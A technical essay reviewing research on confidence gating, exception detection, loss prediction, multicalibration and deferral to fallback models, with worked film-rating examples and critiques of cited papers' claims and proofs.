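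*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many existing outlier detectors measure whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, and that neither shows the input comes from a different distribution. Still, outlier detection, unlike exception detection, needs no record of past errors, so a service can use it on the day it launches.

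### Where the two strategies merge

Exception detection and confidence gating are much more similar to each other than either is to outlier detection. One minus a detector's predicted probability of an exception is a confidence score. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up to ConfidNet, treats failure prediction as setting a threshold on a learned confidence score, as in confidence gating.

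For regression, the best possible gate depends on the conditional variance, *σ*², which one usually estimates from residuals. In *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) assign a loss equal to the squared error to each prediction the system uses and a fixed loss *λ* to each one it rejects. On a given input, the expected loss from using the prediction is *σ*² + *b*², where *b* is the model's bias. The best base model has *b* = 0, so the rule is to use the prediction whenever *σ*² is at most *λ*. This is the regression counterpart of Chow's rule. With *λ* at 0.5, the best system would correct the prediction for B and use it, with an expected loss of 0.25, and would reject the prediction for A.

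Nobody knows *σ*² in advance, so Denis and colleagues train a second model to predict the squared residual from the input. This is the exception-detection method with a different target. The second model estimates *σ*² only if the base model has little bias. If B's bias remains, it predicts 1.25 for B and 1.00 for A, and a gate that can reject only one of them rejects B. Rejecting B is right if the base model can't be changed, but a gate that used *σ*² would reject A.

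The second model can also be the weak point. On 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, rejecting half the predictions of a random forest halved its error. On a smaller dataset on fish toxicity, the error of a support vector machine did not fall steadily as it rejected more predictions. When Denis and colleagues kept that base model but used a random forest to predict its squared residuals, the error did fall steadily. They suspect the original variance estimates were poor. They had also computed the residuals on the base model's own training data, which may have contributed.

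*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) trains the gate together with the predictive model, which outputs a range for each prediction. On the dataset where the effect was largest, joint training gave lower selective error at every level of coverage than adding a gate to a finished model.

Doku also combines the two strategies. One of the confidence scores in the film experiment comes from a logistic regression trained to predict which ratings will have large errors, so it is an exception detector used as a gate. Learning from residuals is therefore not enough reason to reject exception detection, since one of Doku's gates does the same.

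## When a second model can know more than the first model's confidence

One of Doku's own gates learns from past errors, which raises the question of whether a second model can add anything to the base model's confidence. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) answers this almost exactly for classifiers that output probabilities. A second model can forecast the base model's errors better than the base model's own probabilities do only if those probabilities are wrong in a way the second model can detect, and the second model can then be used to correct them.

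### The loss a model's own probabilities imply

Suppose the film service predicts whether a viewer will finish a film. The base model outputs a probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the viewer finishes and 0 otherwise. The squared loss is (*y* − *p*)². If *p* is the true probability, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0.16 at *p* = 0.8. Gollakota and colleagues call this forecast the self-entropy predictor. It needs no training and uses only *p*. It has a counterpart *H*(*p*) for any proper loss, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

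A loss predictor is an error predictor that forecasts this loss. Its advantage is the self-entropy predictor's mean squared error in forecasting the loss minus its own.

Write *ℓ*(*y*, *p*) for the loss. By definition, *H*(*p*) = *p* · *ℓ*(1, *p*) + (1 − *p*) · *ℓ*(0, *p*). Subtracting this from the actual loss gives

- (1 − *p*) · [*ℓ*(1, *p*) − *ℓ*(0, *p*)] if *y* = 1
- −*p* · [*ℓ*(1, *p*) − *ℓ*(0, *p*)] if *y* = 0

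Both lines equal (*y* − *p*) times the same bracket. For a proper loss, the bracket is the slope *H*′(*p*). (Differentiating *H* gives the bracket plus a term for how the expected loss changes with the stated probability, and that term is zero because the expected loss is at its minimum there.) So

actual loss − expected loss = (*y* − *p*) · *H*′(*p*)

For squared loss, the slope is 1 − 2*p*, or −0.6 at *p* = 0.8. If the viewer finishes, the loss is 0.04, which is 0.12 below the expected 0.16. This matches the prediction error times the slope, 0.2 × −0.6 = −0.12.

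The slope depends only on *p*, which is known, so the only unknown on the right is the residual, *y* − *p*. Forecasting how far the loss will depart from its expected value therefore means forecasting the residual and multiplying it by a known factor.

### Two groups with the same score

Suppose the model gives 0.8 to two equally large groups of viewings, one at weekends and one on weekdays.

| | Weekend | Weekday |
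|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True share who finish | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Loss implied by the model's probability | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| True average loss | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The model is calibrated, because 80% of these viewers finish overall. But no gate on its confidence can separate the two groups, since every case has the same score. A loss predictor that takes the day as an input can forecast a loss of 0.07 for one group and 0.25 for the other. The self-entropy predictor is off by 0.09 in both groups, so the loss predictor's advantage is 0.09², or 0.0081. This reduces the mean squared error of the loss forecast from 0.0576 to 0.0495. The remaining error comes from the unpredictability of individual viewers.

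This model is calibrated but not multicalibrated. Multicalibration requires probabilities to match observed frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall. One can look for a violation by giving each case a weight between −1 and 1, based on its inputs and on *p*, and averaging the weight times (*y* − *p*). For a multicalibrated model, this average is zero under every weighting in the allowed class.

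To get from an advantage to a violation, let *s* be the actual loss minus *H*(*p*), and let *d* be the loss predictor's forecast minus *H*(*p*). The advantage is

*a* = E[*s*²] − E[(*s* − *d*)²] = 2E[*d* · *s*] − E[*d*²]

Since E[*d*²] can't be negative, E[*d* · *s*] is at least *a*/2. By the identity, *s* = (*y* − *p*) · *H*′(*p*), so weighting each case by *d* · *H*′(*p*) exposes a violation of at least *a*/2.

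For the other direction, suppose someone finds a function *w*, with values between −1 and 1, for which the weights *w* · *H*′(*p*) expose a violation of size *b*. By the identity, E[*w* · *s*] = *b*. Now use *H*(*p*) + *b* · *w* as the loss forecast. Its advantage is

2*b* · E[*w* · *s*] − *b*² · E[*w*²] ≥ 2*b*² − *b*² = *b*²

In the example, *w* is −1 at weekends and +1 on weekdays, which gives *b* = 0.09. The forecasts are 0.07 and 0.25, and the advantage is exactly *b*².

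The two directions differ in strength. A violation of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001, which could be hard to notice in a small sample. An advantage reveals ordinary miscalibration if the second model receives only *p*, and a failure of multicalibration if it also receives the inputs, as with the weekend and weekday viewings.

### Repairing the base model

A good loss forecast also gives the correction. If the true rate is *r*, the expected loss is *H*(*p*) + (*r* − *p*) · *H*′(*p*), and solving for *r* gives

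*r* = *p* + (forecast loss − *H*(*p*)) / *H*′(*p*)

For weekdays, this is 0.8 + 0.09/(−0.6) = 0.65. The repaired model gives 0.95 and 0.65, and its average loss falls from 0.16 to 0.1375. The loss implied by its probabilities is now correct in each group, so the loss predictor adds no further information, and a gate on the repaired probabilities can separate the groups.

This method works only when the outcome is yes or no. When *p* is 0.8, a higher loss than expected can only mean the true rate is below 0.8. With star ratings, a forecast of a large error doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low.

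*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's expected loss into three parts. Calibration loss comes from scores that don't match the average outcome. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Irreducible loss comes from randomness in the outcome. In the example, the loss of 0.16 consists of 0 calibration loss, 0.0225 grouping loss and 0.1375 irreducible loss. The paper proves that the best decision rule based on the score alone is to recalibrate the score and apply the right threshold. This rule leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

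Whether grouping loss matters depends on the decision threshold. If the service recommends a film whenever the chance of finishing exceeds 50%, it recommends it for both groups before and after the repair. If the service requires 90%, the repair changes the decision for weekend viewings.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) found this problem in real vision and language networks. Even after recalibration, cases with the same score had large hidden differences. In ConvNeXt, an image network, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) addresses the same problem by trying to reorder predictions whose calibrated confidence is equal.

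A base model's predictions can be repaired at scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta applies to hundreds of models. It trains boosted decision trees to predict the outcome from the inputs and the base model's prediction, then uses them to correct that prediction. The corrected predictions may also be miscalibrated, so the method repeats the process until the loss on validation data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the base model's predictions unchanged.

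In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores, on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, it improved log loss, a standard measure of probability forecasts, for 88.7% of more than 120 models. MCGrad needs labelled data and a second model, which is roughly what an exception detector needs. For a yes-or-no prediction, a service that can train a detector can therefore usually try repairing the scores first.

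A repair can also serve users who care about different losses. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a single predictor can nearly match the best loss predictor in a given class for every proper loss that doesn't change too steeply, so users don't each need a separate error predictor.

### The blind spot at one half

For squared loss, the slope *H*′(*p*) is zero at *p* = 0.5. The loss is then 0.25 whether or not the viewer finishes the film, so a second model has nothing to forecast. If the first model outputs 0.5 for every film, the loss implied by its output equals its actual loss, even if viewers finish 95% of the films.

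The signal is weak when the model's probability is near 0.5. If that probability were 0.55 and the true rates were 0.70 and 0.40, the rates would be as far from the model's probability as before, but the advantage would be 0.000225, a thirty-sixth of the earlier 0.0081. A gate tends to reject such predictions first, so an audit based on squared loss could miss rejected cases that a repair would make usable.

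Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. Training on whether the predicted class was right also avoids the problem. The slope is then −1 when the model predicts "yes" and +1 when it predicts "no", so it is never close to zero. In the weekend and weekday example, the advantage on this loss would be 0.15², or 0.0225.

### Where the second model keeps an edge

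The most obvious case is when the second model has extra information. Gollakota and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays, trained on images from many hospitals. The hospital also has doctors' observations and patients' histories, which the model never received. A loss predictor that uses these could forecast errors that can't be predicted from the X-ray model's probabilities. But the same information could also improve the diagnosis, so it's worth trying that before using the information only to flag likely errors.

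The second case is a base model that nobody can change. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention models that are too expensive to retrain or that users can reach only through an online interface. A deployer can still correct the outputs of such models from outside, as MCGrad does. The second model therefore keeps its advantage only when the deployer must use the outputs as they are, for example because a regulator has approved the model without corrections.

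The third case is a model whose predictions include no estimate of their own error. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images, has a separate output that predicts how well each outline overlaps the true one, because an outline alone doesn't indicate its expected error. A predicted rating of 3.9 stars doesn't indicate its expected error either. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that Doku's film-rating detector is redundant, because there is no self-entropy predictor to compare it with.

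Some classifiers are trained with a second output that predicts their loss. If, when training ends, that output still predicts the loss better than the classifier's own confidence does, the main output could have been better. Even so, the second output may have helped during training by showing where the main output was wrong.

### Tests on credit and marketing data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the relationship on two public datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six kinds of base model, from naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) to neural networks, and four kinds of loss predictor. Each loss predictor estimated the base model's squared loss from the inputs and the base model's probability. They measured multicalibration by the largest calibration error in any subgroup, using 13 subgroups for credit and 15 for marketing, defined by features such as occupation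 and education.

The loss predictor's advantage was larger when the base model's multicalibration error was higher, across base models and kinds of loss predictor. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible even within subgroups.

The theorem guarantees that a violation makes some advantage possible, and the experiments show that ordinary regression methods can find it. The experiments also suggest that a second model may find little that a well-trained classifier on tabular data has missed when both have the same inputs, although two datasets are too few to show how common this is.

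### Which part of the gap a second model can close

Rabanser and Papernot connect loss prediction to the selective-classification gap, the shortfall from a perfect ranking defined earlier. They bound the gap at any coverage by a sum of terms:

gap ≤ noise + model error + ranking error

Noise is how often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs. Model error is how much less accurate the base model is than that classifier on the same inputs. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by not accepting the inputs on which the base model is most likely to be right. Two more terms cover sampling error and practical problems such as imperfect training and distribution shift.

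Their formula for model error doesn't match their description, because the formula compares the chance that the prediction is correct with the chance that the label is "yes". Suppose 40% of labels are "yes" regardless of the input and the model always predicts "yes". At 40% coverage the gap is 0.6, but their bound is 0.4. Replacing the chance of a "yes" label with the best classifier's accuracy, as in the definition above, adds the missing 0.2.

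In the weekend and weekday example, the base model predicts that everyone will finish. At 50% coverage, a gate that can't separate the groups gets 80% right. A perfect ranking would get 100%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Accepting only weekend viewings would raise accuracy to 95% and recover 15 of those points. Recovering the other five would require information about which weekend viewers will stop.

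Noise can cause most of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. They chose the quarters by how well humans and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter may also contain questions that are clear but hard for models.

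#### What recalibration can change

Recalibration can't change the gap if it keeps the scores in the same order. Some methods merge scores, which can make ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score in an interval the same value, so the gate can no longer rank cases within that interval.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that includes Rabanser and Papernot's study, gives the figures for the CIFAR-100 comparison described earlier. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. The gap is again an average over all coverage levels.

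| Network and method | Calibration error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, top probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Small network, temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Small network, ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18, top probability | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18, temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18, ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence only if there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw outputs of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, but dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. Such reversals require a particular pattern of raw outputs, so the effect on the gap is usually small.

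The argument also assumes that the recalibration acts on the confidence score itself. Recalibrating the probability of "yes" instead can change how cases rank by confidence, because the confidence in a "no" is one minus that probability. For example, if recalibration lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves a probability of 0.2 unchanged, the "yes" drops from a confidence of 0.9 to 0.7 and now ranks below the "no", which has a confidence of 0.8.

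#### Where a loss predictor helped

Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a second model could do better. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 80% of the training images, then used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the ResNet's mistakes from its internal features.

On CIFAR-100, the loss predictor's advantage over the plain top probability grew substantially during training. It also grew with temperature scaling, as expected if the remaining violations are within subgroups. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed. With ensembles, it stayed near its starting value on both datasets and on StanfordCars, a car photo dataset where the plain network left even more room for improvement.

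They plot the change in advantage since the first pass through the training data, so a flat line shows only that the advantage didn't grow. The CIFAR-10 result also doesn't rule out a second model helping there, since ConfidNet improved on the top probability on that dataset, though with a different network and a different measure.

Rabanser and Papernot also state that if the largest possible advantage is *a*, the ranking error is at most √(2*a*) at every coverage. Their proof omits a division by coverage, and the bound fails when coverage is low. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every case and is right on 80% of them, including all of a particular 1%. The best loss predictor gains only about 0.0004, which would cap the ranking error at about 3 percentage points. But at 1% coverage, accepting only the cases in that 1% gives 100% accuracy, while the confidence gate gets 80%. A strict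 gate can therefore benefit a lot from a second model whose average advantage is tiny.

### One fixed distribution

The equivalence between loss prediction and multicalibration holds for one fixed distribution, because every average in the proof uses the same mix of inputs and the same relation between input and outcome. The proof does not establish which score stays reliable if either changes.

In the weekend and weekday example, the loss predictor keeps its advantage under covariate shift but loses it under concept shift. Suppose weekday viewings rise to 90% of the total but the rates within each group stay the same, which is covariate shift. The true rate among cases scored 0.8 falls to 68%, so the base model is no longer calibrated, but the loss predictor's forecasts of 0.07 and 0.25 are still correct. If instead the two rates swap, which is concept shift, the loss predictor is off by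 0.18 in each group and the self-entropy predictor by 0.09, so the loss predictor's advantage of 0.0081 becomes a disadvantage of 0.0243. Repairing the base model in advance wouldn't have avoided this, because the repaired probabilities depend on the same two rates.

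## Why a large predicted error does not show that intervening will help

Even a perfect forecast of the base model's errors can lead to overriding the wrong cases, because it doesn't measure how well the fallback would do. The base model's prediction for the new film with only three ratings is unreliable, but if the fallback is the film's average rating, it may be no better because it is based on the same three ratings. Overriding helps only where the fallback improves on the base model by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of using it.

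Chow's rule avoids this problem by assigning the same penalty to every rejected character, which is reasonable if the clerk reads all of them equally well. Work on "learning to defer" drops that assumption. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, considers a classifier that can hand an input to an expert, either a person or a larger model. The penalty for deferring is a constant plus the probability that the expert gets that input wrong. If the penalty is only the constant, this reduces to Chow's rule.

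### The optimal deferral rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cascade, where a cheap model runs first and an expensive one runs only on the inputs that the rule passes on. Let *η*₁(*x*) be the probability that the base model is right on input *x*, *η*₂(*x*) the probability that the fallback is right, and *c* the cost of using the fallback, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. The expected loss is 1 − *η*₁(*x*) with the base model and 1 − *η*₂(*x*) + *c* with the fallback, so the fallback is the better choice when

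*η*₂(*x*) − *η*₁(*x*) > *c*

Making the better choice on each input also gives the lowest total loss. If the service has a budget instead of a price, say enough for a tenth of its inputs, it should rank inputs by the gain, *η*₂ − *η*₁, and send the top tenth. (If the fallback were free and as good as any model could be, the gain would be the base model's error minus the noise, which is the excess risk that Lahlou and colleagues estimate.)

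In a separate example with two new inputs, A and B, the base model predicts whether a viewer will finish a film, and the fallback is a larger model.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's error rate | 50% | 20% |
| Fallback's error rate | 50% | 2% |
| Gain from the fallback | 0 | 0.18 |

If the base model is calibrated, its confidence is 0.5 on A and 0.8 on B, so a gate sends A to the fallback first. A detector that predicts wrong answers also ranks A first, because the risk of error is 0.5 on A and 0.2 on B. Suppose half of all inputs are like A and half like B, and the service can run the fallback on only half of them. Sending the A inputs leaves the overall error rate unchanged at 35%, while sending the B inputs cuts it to 26%. Both scores in this example are already perfectly accurate about the base model, so better error prediction wouldn't help.

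### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove that a confidence gate does as well as the optimal rule if *η*₁ and *η*₁ − *η*₂ put all inputs in the same order, so that the fallback gains most where the base model is least reliable. The simplest case is a fallback with the same error rate on every input, like Chow's clerk. The fallback can also do worse on hard inputs, as long as its accuracy varies less than the base model's. If the base model is right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time on three kinds of input and the fallback 80%, 90% and 97%, the gains are 30, 10 and 2 points, and the gate picks the inputs in the right order. A and B break the condition because the base model's accuracy rises by 30 points from A to B and the fallback's by 48.

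They prove that the condition is sufficient. They also call it necessary, but it isn't. If the fallback is better by the same 10 points on every input, it makes no difference which inputs the service sends to it, so a confidence gate does as well as any other way of choosing them. The condition concerns the true probability of being right, so a real confidence score must also rank inputs by that probability, which is Doku's condition C1.

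*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) describes confidence gating as "remarkably hard to surpass in most natural settings" for classification. Learned rules gave better results on generated text, but part of the difficulty there is reducing the probabilities of many words to one confidence score.

### Three tests on images

The service can't run the fallback to find out whether it should run the fallback, since it would then have paid the cost already. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the gain from the base model's output alone: its predicted class, its ten highest probabilities and their overall spread. The training label for their main version depends on both models:

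| Base model | Fallback | Error label | Gain label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |

The gain label, averaged over similar inputs, equals *η*₂ − *η*₁, the quantity in the optimal rule. An exception detector trains on the error label, which is the same for the last two rows, so the learned rule's success is not evidence for exception detection. The learned rule also needs more data, because training it requires running both models on the same labelled inputs. A service that has logged only its base model's errors can't compute the gain label.

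In the first experiment, the base model could recognise all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the fallback was a larger network trained on every dog image but only a fraction of the rest. The confidence gate sent the fallback difficult images of all kinds, including many non-dogs on which the fallback was worse than the base model. The learned rule sent mostly dogs and was more accurate, especially when it could defer only a few images. When the fallback had trained on all the images, the learned rule had little or no advantage. Narasimhan and colleagues found the same pattern with their own learned rules. Confidence gating did badly when it sent many inputs to specialist fallbacks, but was competitive with the learned rules when the fallbacks had trained on every class.

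In the second experiment, the training images for 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 had random labels. Both models learned little about those classes, so images from them resembled input A, with low confidence and nothing to gain from deferring. The gate used a large share of its deferrals on these images, and the learned rule did better over a wide range of deferral rates. The result also held on a version of ImageNet with real labelling mistakes, at a noise rate of 60%.

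The third experiment tested label shift, a form of distribution shift. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both models on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 50 or 75 of the classes had only 50 images each and the others had 500, then tested them on equal numbers of images from every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, so the learned rule deferred images from those classes to it. The rule's advantage over confidence-based deferral grew as more classes became rare.

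This result can't settle how learned rules behave under shift, because it's unclear what the rule trained on. The appendix gives the number of held-out images, 5,000, but not whether their class proportions were skewed like the training data or equal like the test data. If they were skewed, the rule kept working on a distribution it hadn't seen. If they were equal, only the two base models faced a shift, and the rule had 5,000 labels from the new distribution. There is some evidence that they were equal. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if the base models used all 500 for each common class, any separate images of those classes must have come from the balanced test set. But the figure of 500 may include images that were held out from the base models' training.

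The learned rule can also fail without any shift. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage became harder to predict. The rule then fitted its training data far better than the test data, even though its network had only two small hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, and 10,000 images to learn from. Gain depends on both models' mistakes, and when the fallback model's mistakes are unpredictable, a rule can do no better than use the base model's confidence.

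### Small and large language models

A signal that predicts a language model's errors well can be much worse at predicting when deferring to a larger model will help. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) had a small model answer each of 250 school maths problems ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed. Disagreement predicted the small model's errors with an AUC of 0.871, but the AUC was 0.734 for predicting cases where the small model was wrong and a model twelve times its size was right. They attribute the drop to the fact that both models solve the easy problems and fail on the hardest, so deferring helps most at medium difficulty, while the risk of error keeps rising with difficulty. In a small pilot on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions, and no signal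 could have made deferral useful on those.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for how much of an error signal turns into gain. Compare deferring the lowest-scoring inputs with deferring the same number at random, and average the difference in accuracy over all deferral rates. For two models it is

average gain = *a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(AUC₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(AUC₂ − ½)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of the base model and the fallback, and each AUC measures how well the same score separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones. The second term is the penalty for flagging inputs that the fallback also gets wrong. In the maths experiment, the accuracies were 37.2% and 48.4% and the AUCs 0.871 and 0.639, which gives 0.087 − 0.035, or about 5 percentage points. The accuracies that Pishehvar and colleagues measured at different deferral rates average out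 to almost the same figure.

An error signal can still be useful. Sending 56% of the problems to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, which beat using the large model for everything, because only the small model was right on 8.8% of the problems. But if a small-model answer takes 1 unit of compute and a large-model answer takes 12, the ten small-model answers plus the deferrals took 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for always using the large model. A later run with five small-model answers used 11.6 units and reached 52.0% accuracy.

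Bouchard also compared scores trained on correctness with scores trained on gain, using the same gain label as Jitkrittum and colleagues. Both kinds of score use numerical summaries of the question and the answer. The table shows how many percentage points a two-model cascade added to the accuracy of the best single model on the same budget.

| Benchmark | Best of five untrained confidence scores | Trained on correctness | Trained on gain |
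|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.09 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Scores trained to predict gain beat scores trained to predict correctness on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.7 points. An untrained confidence score did best on two benchmarks, but picking the best of five such scores after seeing the results makes untrained scores look better than they are. When the trained scores used only word probabilities, training on gain instead of correctness changed the result by less than 0.6 points.

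### Repairs that break right answers

Sometimes the fallback is the same model with a warning or a second try, and the intervention itself can then do damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict when an AI agent, a language model working through a task in steps, was going to fail. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that the system turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

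*p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

which is positive only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

The critic had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data, but intervening lowered one agent's success rate on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 64% to about 38%. In a 50-task pilot with another agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test intervening raised its success rate by up to 2.8 points. The estimate of *d* is rough because the pilot had so few successes.

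Vasudev and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy. A critic with no false alarms would never disturb a task that was going well, so *d* would be zero. For success to fall from 64% to 38%, the critic must have interrupted roughly 40% or more of the tasks the agent would have completed. A critic with a good AUC can still interrupt that many, because an agent takes up to 15 steps and each is another chance for a false alarm. Their stronger evidence is their estimate that even a perfect critic would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, because the interventions seldom rescued a failing task.

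Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar problem with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. The probe detected the inserted error with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants, and also flagged kinds of error left out of its training. But it did no better than chance at predicting which of the corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.53. It flagged nearly all of them, including those that the model would have got right anyway.

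They then tried three repairs on 65 corrupted problems with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B:

| Repair after the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one the probe rates least suspicious | 4 | 1 |

Regenerating the previous step changed 37 outcomes, but chance could easily produce the 21 to 16 split between them. Sampling several next steps looks safer, and on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rescued four answers and broke none, but these counts are too small to show that it is safe. The abstract says that rechecking and regeneration both break about as many answers as they rescue, but rechecking changed no outcomes on these 65 problems.

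Whether regeneration helped seemed to depend on the type of error. When the inserted mistake was a wrong unit, such as hours for minutes, regeneration corrected seven wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. On the other four types combined, it corrected 14 and made 15 wrong. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the repair by the type of error, but they have no classifier to identify the type, and they had only 9 to 16 problems of each type.

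## What happens to exception labels when the data or the model changes

An exception detector that works on this year's errors may fail on next year's. Doku attributes this to the labels rather than the classifier. When the data change, different cases become exceptions, so the pattern the detector learned from the old ones no longer holds.

Doku's explanation splits the outcome into three parts:

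*y* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*, *t*) + *ε*

Here *f* is stable structure, such as a viewer's lasting taste for westerns. *g* depends on a context *t* that the service doesn't observe, such as mood or season, and *ε* is noise. If the base model's estimate of *f* is *f̂*, then

residual = (*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*)) + *g*(*x*, *t*) + *ε*

In these terms, structural uncertainty comes from a poor estimate of *f* and contextual uncertainty from *g*. The exception label shows only that the total is large, so a case gets the same label whether the cause is a badly estimated taste or a passing mood. Doku argues that context dominates as time passes, and that "yesterday's exceptions are not today's exceptions."

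This explanation leaves out noise, which can also produce exceptions. A divisive film with thousands of ratings has many exceptions, even if the base model has estimated *f* perfectly and no context matters. Also, context makes the labels unstable only when the distribution of contexts changes. If viewers are in a bad mood one evening in ten, this year and next, the share of exceptions stays the same.

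Doku presents the claim as a proposition with three parts: the distribution of residuals shifts, the set of exceptions changes, and the detector's AUC falls, by about 0.1 in Doku's experiments. Doku gives no proof, and the first and third parts are measured results. The second part is trivial if taken literally, because new ratings come from new viewer-film pairs.

A more useful question is whether the chance of an exception changes for a given kind of input. Call this chance *e*(*x*):

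*e*(*x*) = P(|*y* − *ŷ*(*x*)| > cutoff, given *x*)

where *ŷ*(*x*) is the base model's prediction. It depends on the relation of outcome to input, on the base model and on the cutoff, but not on how common each kind of input is.

### A new mix of inputs

Covariate shift therefore leaves *e*(*x*) unchanged, but it can still sharply reduce the detector's AUC. Suppose 75% of ratings come from regular viewers, whose ratings are exceptions 2% of the time, and 25% come from occasional viewers, whose ratings are exceptions 14% of the time. Overall, 5% of ratings are exceptions. A detector that scores each rating by its group's true exception rate has an AUC of 0.74.

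Now suppose all new ratings come from occasional viewers. The exception rate rises to 14%, and the AUC falls to 0.5 because every case has the same score. The shift in residuals and the fall in AUC match the first and third parts of Doku's proposition. But the risk for occasional viewers has not changed, and the detector's estimate of 14% is still correct. A fall in AUC alone therefore does not show that the labels have changed.

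Medical statisticians know this effect well, because doctors often use a risk model on patients unlike those in its training data. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a model that gives the true risk at every input stays calibrated when only the mix of those inputs changes, though its AUC can go up or down. This result doesn't apply to the model that gave 0.8 to both weekend and weekday viewings, which was calibrated only on average and lost its calibration when weekday viewings became more common.

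The AUC of a single model can vary a lot between groups of real patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016) examined a model of heart-disease risk in 364 general practices. Its AUC averaged 0.83, but Riley, Ensor and colleagues estimated that it could be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.88 in a new practice. They name differences in the mix of patients as a major cause of such variation. Patients who are more alike are harder to rank, so the AUC can vary even when every risk factor has the same effect everywhere.

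A stable AUC can be just as misleading, because AUC depends on both the spread of a predictor and the strength of its effect. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a risk model with a single predictor. When the predictor had a narrower spread in the new population but the same effect, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. When the spread was 1.5 times as wide and the effect two-thirds as strong, the two changes cancelled out and the AUC stayed at 0.92, even though the model's probabilities were now wrong.

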